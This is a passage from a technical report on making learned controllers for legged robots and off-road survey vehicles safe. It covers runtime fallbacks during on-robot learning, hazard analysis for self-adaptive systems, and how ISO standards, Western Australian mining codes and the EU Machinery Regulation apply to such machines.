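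Two policies for the same task can also differ in ways that a pass/fail result doesn't show. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) reports that a legged robot hit its shanks in 33 of 50 trips up and down a staircase with a baseline policy, but never with a policy trained by a different method. Another retraining could reverse this improvement, and a team that recorded only whether the robot reached the top might not notice.

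Learning on the robot itself is the hardest case. In *SHOES* (2026), a legged robot adapted its walking policy to new footwear while a program kept its exploratory movements within fixed bounds. It completed 30,000 learning steps, or about ten minutes at 50 commands a second, without crossing the bounds or needing an emergency intervention. Shoes change the robot's leg length and grip, so engineers would have to recalculate even its physical limits.

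| Part of the safety argument | Frozen policy | Retrained at the factory | Learning on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, geometry, static tipping angle | Still valid | Still valid | Still valid |
| Behaviour near the limits | Still valid in the tested conditions | Test again before each release | Changes between tests |
| Hours without a failure | Keep adding up | Start again from zero | Spread over many versions |
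| Alarm thresholds | Set for each site | Set for each release and site | Can become wrong during work |

The first row applies only if nobody changes the load, wheels or feet. Alarm thresholds depend on the policy because engineers set them from recordings of normal driving. If a new policy passes closer to bushes than the old one, ordinary driving may produce higher danger scores and more false alarms. If the old policy drove roughly and the new one drives smoothly, the threshold may be too high to catch a real hazard in time.

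The biggest problem for machines that learn separately is getting enough test hours on each policy. After a week, a company with 100 such vehicles has 100 different policies, all still changing, and each has at most a week's record.

### How a fallback limits on-machine learning

Testers cannot keep up with a policy that changes every few minutes, so researchers let the policy control the robot only inside a stated safe region. They use the Simplex arrangement, with the policy as the main controller and a fallback that takes over near the region's edge until the robot is back inside.

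An early form comes from Google. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, had a 12.7 kg Unitree A1 quadruped learn new gaits on the real robot. The fallback took over if any of these conditions held:

- The body was lower than 0.2 m or higher than 0.3 m.
- The body rolled or pitched by more than 0.26 radians (15 degrees).
- The robot moved sideways faster than 0.5 m/s.
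- The body rolled faster than 0.5 radians per second.

In simulation, the fallback returned control only if a simplified model predicted that the learner would stay out of these states for a set time. This check took too much computing power on the real robot, so the fallback ran for a fixed one second instead. A programmed fallback worked better on the hardware than a learned one.

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports that the robot did not fall during 45 minutes of learning an energy-saving gait or 29 minutes of learning to walk with its feet close together. It fell four times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. Each use of the fallback reduced the learner's reward. As the robot learned the energy-saving gait, the share of time the fallback was in control dropped from 20% to almost nothing. In two-leg balancing, it dropped only from 82.5%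 to 67.5%.

### From a simulated quadruped to a real forest

Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, used a region with only two conditions. Their simulated Unitree Go2 had a target speed of 0.4 m/s and a target body height of 0.3 m, and the safety set was:

> |v − 0.4| ≤ 0.4 m/s and |h − 0.3| ≤ 0.15 m

Here v is the forward speed and h is the body height. The learner controlled the robot while both errors stayed within 70% of these limits (0.28 m/s and 0.105 m). When the robot crossed that inner boundary, the fallback updated a physics model from the latest sensor readings and used it to steer the robot back. After ten time steps, the learner resumed control. The learner also trained on recordings of what the fallback had done.

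The researchers tested versions of each learner saved after 1,500, 3,000 and 4,500 training episodes on uneven simulated ground with trees and rocks.

| Controller | After 1,500 episodes | After 3,000 | After 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with fallback | Collided | Reached the goal in 48.6 s | Reached the goal in 45.4 s |
| Phy-DRL (baseline) | Fell | Collided | Followed four waypoints in 56.6 s without a fall or collision, but not recorded as a success |
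| CLF-DRL (baseline) | Fell and collided | Fell | Fell |

The fallback alone reached the goal in 59.3 s, so learning made the robot faster. The table reports only one outcome per version, which is not enough to calculate a failure rate.

Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) explain in *Real-DRL* that the gap between the inner and outer boundaries is needed because computing, communication and motors all cause delays, so a fallback that waited for the outer boundary would act too late. They require the fallback to keep the robot inside the outer boundary, issue only commands the robot can carry out, and bring the robot back to the learner's region by the end of the fallback's turn. Their proof assumes a limit on the error of the physics model. They acknowledge that this limit cannot always be guaranteed, for example in snow squalls, and add a program that estimates the error and tries to compensate for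 it.

Their method worked on a real quadruped indoors, including when someone kicked the robot or a load of about 4 pounds dropped on its back. They tested icy, uneven ground only in simulation. Two rival methods with fallbacks failed there, one with a fall and the other with a collision.

*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, August 2026) applied the method in a real forest. It kept the condition on body height and replaced the one on speed with a distance of at least 1.2 m from obstacles. The fallback takes over once the robot has left the set of states that meet both conditions, and returns control when the robot is back inside. There is no inner boundary, but the closer the robot gets to the edge of the set, the more the program blends the learner's commands with actions it recorded from the fallback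 in similar situations.

The researchers compared four methods with fallbacks on a forest path of rounded stones and packed dirt. Each robot made 20 trips while it learned.

| Method | Lost balance | Collided | Entered ground beyond its abilities | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues (2026) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Mao and colleagues | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
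| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The paper prints the last figure as "118/20", so the 11 here comes from subtracting the failures. The new method's advantage in balance is probably not due to chance, although successive trips by a learning robot are not independent. As with the drone's 20 baseline flights, the true rate could be as high as 14%. The researchers also tested a three-wheeled off-road vehicle, but only in simulation, and they report its rewards, not its accidents.

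### Hazard analysis for the program that makes the changes

A learning program can cause a hazard even if the driving policy and the brakes work as intended at the start of the day. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to cover such programs. Its reference model divides the machine into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which changes the managed system. The managing system contains a monitor, an analyser, a planner and an executor, which share a store of knowledge about the machine, its surroundings and its goals. Probes carry measurements to the managing system, and effectors apply its changes. Analysts can also add people or programs that alter its goals.

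The team then classifies each kind of change, and the class determines what it must examine:

- **Type 0** changes do not affect safety functions. The team still checks for interference, such as a probe that requests so much data that it slows down a controller.
- **Type I** changes come from a list of options that are safe in all expected conditions. The team asks how the program could apply an option that is not on the list, for instance because of corrupted data.
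- **Type II** options are safe only under stated conditions. The team also asks what happens if the monitor is late or wrong about those conditions.
- **Type III** options have no safety evidence in advance, so the program must assess them during operation. The team also considers a late or missing switch to a fail-safe state, and goals that are outdated or in conflict.

Choosing between several tested walking policies according to the terrain would be Type II. Learning new weights on the robot is Type III.

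Diemert and Weber applied the method to three systems:

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Delta IoT, a wireless sensor network | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| UNDERSEA, an underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

In one underwater scenario, a sensor slows down and the monitor correctly detects the change. But the stored model of how accuracy depends on speed is wrong, so the analyser picks too high a speed and the vehicle records inaccurate data. A survey vehicle could make a similar error if its learning program relies on an outdated model of tyre grip.

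The counts show that the method produces results, but Diemert and Weber did not test whether it finds more than plain STPA or whether different analysts would reach the same results. None of the three systems is a learned walking or driving policy. The reference model also assumes that the program analyses and plans each change before making it.

That assumption exposes a gap in the quadruped studies. Their programs monitor the robot's state but do not assess each new set of weights before the robot uses it, so only the safe region and the fallback protect against a bad update.

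### Whether a fixed envelope makes learning harmless

A fixed envelope allows the learner to do anything inside it safely only if the fallback can recover the robot from every state in which it takes over and the listed conditions cover every harm that matters. Both requirements can fail, especially on new terrain.

The learner influences how the robot reaches the edge of the safety envelope, and therefore what the fallback has to recover from. In simulations by Yang and colleagues at Google, the robot fell in 2.5% of training runs when it learned to walk with its feet close together, and in 9.5% when it learned to pace, moving both legs on one side together. The fallback used a different gait, and the sudden change made the robot wobble.

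Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, kept the safety mechanism the same and varied how much of the network could change. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Their method freezes the weights W₀ of each layer and learns a small correction:

> W = W₀ + BA

B and A are thin matrices, so for a layer with 256 inputs and 512 outputs, the smallest version has 768 adjustable numbers instead of 131,072. With full fine-tuning, the robot failed an average of 7.5 times while relearning to trot and 17.5 times while relearning to jump (the paper's text gives 27). With small corrections, the averages were 0 and 2. The starting policy was deliberately fragile, so these numbers don't predict failures in normal use. But both methods had failures, so the safety mechanism did not make the learner's changes harmless.

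The results of the forest trips support the same conclusion. The fallback in the 2026 study included the physics-based controller of Mao and colleagues. Their own method lost balance in 7 of 20 trips, so a fallback with a safety proof did not always keep the robot upright on loose stones. The 2026 system's fallback also had a route planner, so the learner may not explain the whole difference between the two systems.

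New ground can also leave the fallback too little time. In the 2025 study, the fallback takes over when the body sinks to a height of 0.195 m, and the safety limit is 0.15 m. If the robot sinks into soft soil at 0.1 m/s, the fallback has 0.45 s to stop it, which is enough. If a crust of soil collapses and the body drops freely from its normal height, the fallback has about 0.03 s, which is too short for the legs to find new support.

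The list of safety conditions can also omit a hazard, so that a dangerous state counts as safe. In the 2025 study, the earliest learner with a fallback collided with an obstacle, and its conditions covered only speed and height. A robot leaning 30 degrees at normal height and speed would also have counted as safe. The 2026 study added obstacles to the list, but its robot still once entered ground it could not handle.

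A condition can make the robot less safe. With a target speed of 0.4 m/s, the 2025 learner's region excludes speeds below 0.12 m/s. If the learner slowed the robot to a stop for a person on foot, the fallback would take over and aim for about 0.36 m/s, unless the planner had already lowered the target.

A controller can also learn a harmful behavior without leaving the region. The Google robot learned to use 34% less energy by stepping less often. On a path with roots, such a gait might make it trip more, and none of the conditions would indicate a problem until it was falling.

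A team can reduce these risks by letting the survey vehicle learn only on closed ground, then freezing the policy and testing it before the vehicle returns to the public hillside. The team can then treat the learned changes like a factory update, which is easier to manage. If the vehicle has to adapt during work, the team could allow only small corrections to the released weights and store the original version so an operator can restore it. Before the vehicle learns on a new type of ground, the team should also deliberately trigger the fallback there, at the highest speeds and steepest tilts the region permits.

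## Standards and rules for off-road autonomous machines

A team that has tested a policy and its fallback still has to convince a customer, an insurer or a regulator that the machine's limits are acceptable. Shared standards would make this easier, but most apply to one type of machine in one type of place, such as a factory, a mine or a farm. Usually, none of them covers a learned controller on a public hillside.

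### Robots that fall without power

The closest standard for a quadruped is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It applies to robots with two legs, four legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft open for comments (ISO stage 30.20), so its requirements could still change.

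Work on the standard formally began in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 said in a talk reported by ZDNet Korea (2026) that she expects publication around May 2028. According to the proposal, which the trade association MTA circulated for comment in 2025, the standard is needed because ISO's standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, its standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and its standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

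Balancing robots need their own rules mainly because of how they stop. An emergency stop normally cuts the power to a machine's motors. This stops the survey vehicle, whatever the driving policy is doing, if springs apply the brakes when the power fails. A quadruped would collapse without motor power, and on a slope it may then roll. If the trunk of a 50 kg robot drops freely by 0.5 m, it reaches the ground in about 0.3 s with about 245 joules of energy, enough to injure a child underneath.

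A quadruped that lowers itself before switching off avoids falling but needs power for a few more seconds. Its developers therefore have to show that the lowering routine still works after likely faults, whereas the vehicle's developers can rely largely on the springs.

The draft allows for ground of "varying elevations", which may include hillsides, but only in workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access. It excludes underground use, non-industrial use and the hazards of severe conditions such as extreme climates. Its examples of severe conditions do not include ordinary rain, so it is unclear whether the draft covers its hazards. The standard would cover a quadruped inspecting a fenced power station, but not the same robot running the same policy on a public footpath. For non-industrial places, ISO refers developers to ISO 13482, the service robot standard.

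ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* (working draft ISO 26058-1) poses a similar problem for the survey vehicle. It is also limited to workplaces closed to the public, and it excludes farming, forestry, earth-moving and mining machines. Those exclusions rule out most of the jobs that take a wheeled machine onto rough ground.

### Mines and earth-moving sites

The rules for mines are more mature. ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining — Autonomous and semi-autonomous machine system safety* (2019), is in its second edition, which ISO confirmed as current in 2024. It applies to autonomous earth-moving machines and to mobile mining machines above and below ground. ISO says many of its provisions can also apply to other autonomous machines on the same worksites, so the survey vehicle's developers could use some of them for work in a quarry.

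Much of the standard's protection comes from controlling the site. The first edition, ISO (2017), defines an *autonomous operating zone* as a designated area where machines may run autonomously, with physical or electronic controls on who and what enters. A mine can control entry by putting a gate across a haul road, but this isn't possible on a hillside with public footpaths.

The 2017 edition's rules on stopping are easier to transfer. Someone must be able to stop every machine from a safe distance, and the machine may then move again only when an operator intervenes. Each machine also needs an "approach mode" in which it stays still unless someone on board acts. This mode could have protected the operators in Western Australia who were about to board two trucks when they drove off, if the operators had waited for its indicator. The survey vehicle has no cab, but a switch on its body could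 serve the same purpose.

Machines must also be able to brake safely in adverse conditions, but only within the operating environment the developer specifies. A machine that slides on wet clay can therefore meet this requirement if the developer specifies only dry gravel.

An annex to the current edition lists significant hazards. The annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance and sets no requirements, and ISO's 2017 text requires a separate risk assessment. In its clause on perception, ISO distinguishes four failures:

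- The system detects an object late or not at all.
- It detects an object that does not exist.
- It puts a real object in the wrong place.
- It misclassifies an object.

These categories work for learned perception because testers can check each one without interpreting a network. They would cover failing to detect a walker and detecting a ditch that isn't there. They fit soft soil less well, since a bog is not an object in the usual sense. The standard has a separate clause on digital terrain maps, but ISO defines these as descriptions of a site's topography, which need not include how firm or slippery the ground is.

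The clauses also cover perception, navigation and task planning separately. A policy that turns a camera image directly into a speed and a turning rate combines at least perception and navigation, so its developers would have to decide which requirements apply to which outputs. None of the clause headings mentions machine learning. The standard therefore does not exclude a learned controller, but its structure suits a programmed one better.

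### Farms

ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors — Safety of partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machinery* (2024) replaces a single set of rules for farm machinery with a multi-part standard, ISO 18497. Part 1 covers design principles and vocabulary, part 2 obstacle protection systems, part 3 autonomous operating zones, and part 4 verification and validation. The parts set out principles intended to help with writing more specific requirements later.

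Published descriptions of part 3 differ. The standards catalogue Genorma describes the 2024 final draft as principles for designing operating zones. BSI says part 3 does not cover the zone itself, including its location, its boundaries and the risk that a machine leaves it by mistake. If BSI's description is correct, a farmer whose field borders a footpath would need to look elsewhere for rules on where to set the boundary.

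ISO 18497 groups machines by how much they do without an operator, regardless of whether their controllers are learned or programmed. The machine's use matters more than the type of controller. Developers of the survey vehicle could reasonably treat it as an agricultural machine if it measured crops, but not if it measured erosion on the next hillside, even if the ground, the policy and the danger to walkers were identical.

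### Western Australia's codes for mines

Western Australia has a code of practice for autonomous mining machines, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). The Australian government directory ABLIS still listed it in May 2026. Under the code, a company must submit a plan to the regulator that describes the system's limitations, its autonomous areas and how it fails safely. The controls should make the operation at least as safe as a comparable manned one, even when communications fail.

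The code lists possible risks, including sliding or skidding, junctions that exist in the software but not on the ground, and a remote restart by someone who cannot tell what is around the machine. Western Australia's regulator reported the two trucks' restart in 2021, six years after the code listed remote restarts as a risk. The list is useful, but a mine still has to turn each entry into a control that works on site.

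The code gives little guidance on weather and sets no thresholds for rainfall, friction or visibility at which trucks must slow down or stop. It lists "cease operations during adverse weather" as an example of how a mine could avoid a risk. It also says that planners should consider "potentially harsh conditions" when they assess roads, and that workers should know what happens when environmental conditions change.

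*Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), a newer code from the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, lists "environmental conditions or extreme weather" among the risks of mine traffic. It also covers the grade, camber and drainage of roads, which affect how easily a truck slides, whether or not it has a driver.

Both codes allow a mine operator to use another method if it is at least as safe. Courts may treat a code as evidence of what people in the industry knew about a hazard and its controls. An operator that ignored wet roads would therefore struggle to claim that nobody had foreseen the danger, but neither code specifies how fast its trucks could go.

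### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The original text gave the date as 14 January, according to IBF Solutions' list of corrections. The regulation covers machinery in general, so it would probably apply to both the survey vehicle and the quadruped if their makers sold them in the EU.

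*The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the farm machinery association CEMA, summarises the new rules for autonomous mobile machines. A machine must travel safely in a defined working area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection. On an unfenced hillside, it would therefore need to detect people. The rules also provide for a human supervisor, who receives alerts and can stop the machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position.

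Makers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also consider the machines' later behaviour in the risk assessment. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning, have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour and ensure a safety function.

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour in technical terms. The term could cover only controllers that keep learning after release, or it could also cover frozen networks, because training produced their behaviour. Intertek (2025) argues that it covers far more than many technologists would assume. As a testing firm, Intertek has some interest in the broader reading, but it would still be risky for developers of frozen policies to rely on the narrower one.

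In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) clarified the term "safety function" in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. For the Act's purposes, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for automation or convenience do not qualify.

If authorities interpret the Machinery Regulation the same way, a learned alarm that stops the survey vehicle before a ditch would have a safety function, but the driving policy might count as automation. The quadruped is harder to classify because one policy both moves it and keeps it from falling onto someone. A learned routine for lowering the robot in an emergency would almost certainly have a safety function, which gives developers another reason to use a programmed routine.

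The Omnibus also removed most of the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. According to the law firm Cooley, a safety component in a machine could previously have fallen under both the AI Act's high-risk rules and the Machinery Regulation. The amendment moves the Machinery Regulation to another section of an annex to the AI Act. AI requirements for machinery should instead come through delegated acts, detailed rules that the European Commission adopts under an existing law. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* stresses that the regulation still applies from January 2027. Developers may therefore have to design a machine before they know all of its AI requirements.

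The regulation sets safety goals, and EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, notes that harmonised European standards supply most of the technical details. The German standards body DIN lists the draft for balancing robots as a planned European standard. If European bodies adopt the draft with its present scope, the standard will not cover a quadruped on a public hillside, although the regulation will.

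### How the rules apply to the two example machines

The table assumes that both machines work autonomously on a hillside open to walkers.

| Rule | Survey vehicle | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1, balancing robots (draft) | Does not apply: stable without power | Does not apply: public site |
| ISO 26058-1, industrial mobile robots (draft) | Does not apply: public site | Does not apply: public site, balancing robot |
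| ISO 17757, earth-moving and mining | Useful as guidance only | Useful as guidance only |
| ISO 18497, farm machinery | Applies only if it counts as a farm machine | Applies only if it counts as a farm machine |
| Western Australia's autonomous mining code | Does not apply outside a mine | Does not apply outside a mine |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Probably applies if sold in the EU | Probably applies if sold in the EU |

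If the hillside were fenced off as a closed industrial site, the draft for balancing robots would cover the quadruped and the draft for industrial mobile robots would cover the vehicle. The terrain would be the same, but controlling access would remove much of the danger to people walking there. Restricting a standard to closed sites is therefore reasonable, even though it leaves out the places where a failure could hurt the most people.

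### Fixed limits or a safety argument

Regulators could fill the gap with fixed limits, such as a maximum slope or a rainfall level at which work must stop. They could also require a safety argument, a documented case with evidence that a machine is acceptably safe in a stated operating domain. SACE is a method for building such an argument.

Fixed limits are easy to enforce. An inspector can check a slope with an inclinometer and rainfall with a gauge, without understanding neural networks. A competitor cannot gain time by accepting more risk, and retraining a policy does not change the limit. A numerical rainfall limit also applies without interpretation, whereas a rule about "adverse weather" leaves the decision to whoever is on shift.

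A numeric slope limit is hard to choose because stopping distance also depends on the friction of the ground. By the braking formula from the section on margins, a vehicle traveling at 3 m/s down a 10-degree slope needs 1.4 m to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.5, but almost 20 m if it is 0.2. A 10-degree limit is therefore needlessly strict on dry gravel but dangerous on slick clay. Regulators could set separate limits for each soil and moisture level, but the list would soon be as long as a developer's own test plan.

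With a safety argument, a developer can set different limits for gravel and clay and has to justify each one. A regulator can then challenge an assumption, such as the lowest friction the vehicle will meet. This approach is also better suited to new technology. Franklin describes the three-year schedule for the balancing-robot standard as fast, but a company that retrains its policy every month would release 36 versions in that time.

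However, the developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence. A regulator needs staff skilled enough to notice missing evidence, such as tests in tall grass, and has to review the argument again when the control policy changes. Evidence about rare failures will also be limited, because it takes so many failure-free hours to collect. Western Australia requires autonomous operations to be at least as safe as manned ones. This benchmark is hard to apply to the survey vehicle, because the result may depend on which manned operation the developer picks for comparison. A surveyor on foot poses almost no danger to walkers, while one driving a quad bike could roll it onto them.

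Regulators can avoid some of these problems by specifying the required outcome and letting the developer choose the method. They could require the survey vehicle to stop within 3 m whenever a person steps into its path, on any ground in its operating domain, and to stay still until an operator has checked the surroundings. An inspector could test the vehicle against both rules on a wet slope after every retraining. The developer would still need a safety argument for dangers that a short test cannot reproduce, such as a soil crust that breaks only after a week of rain.
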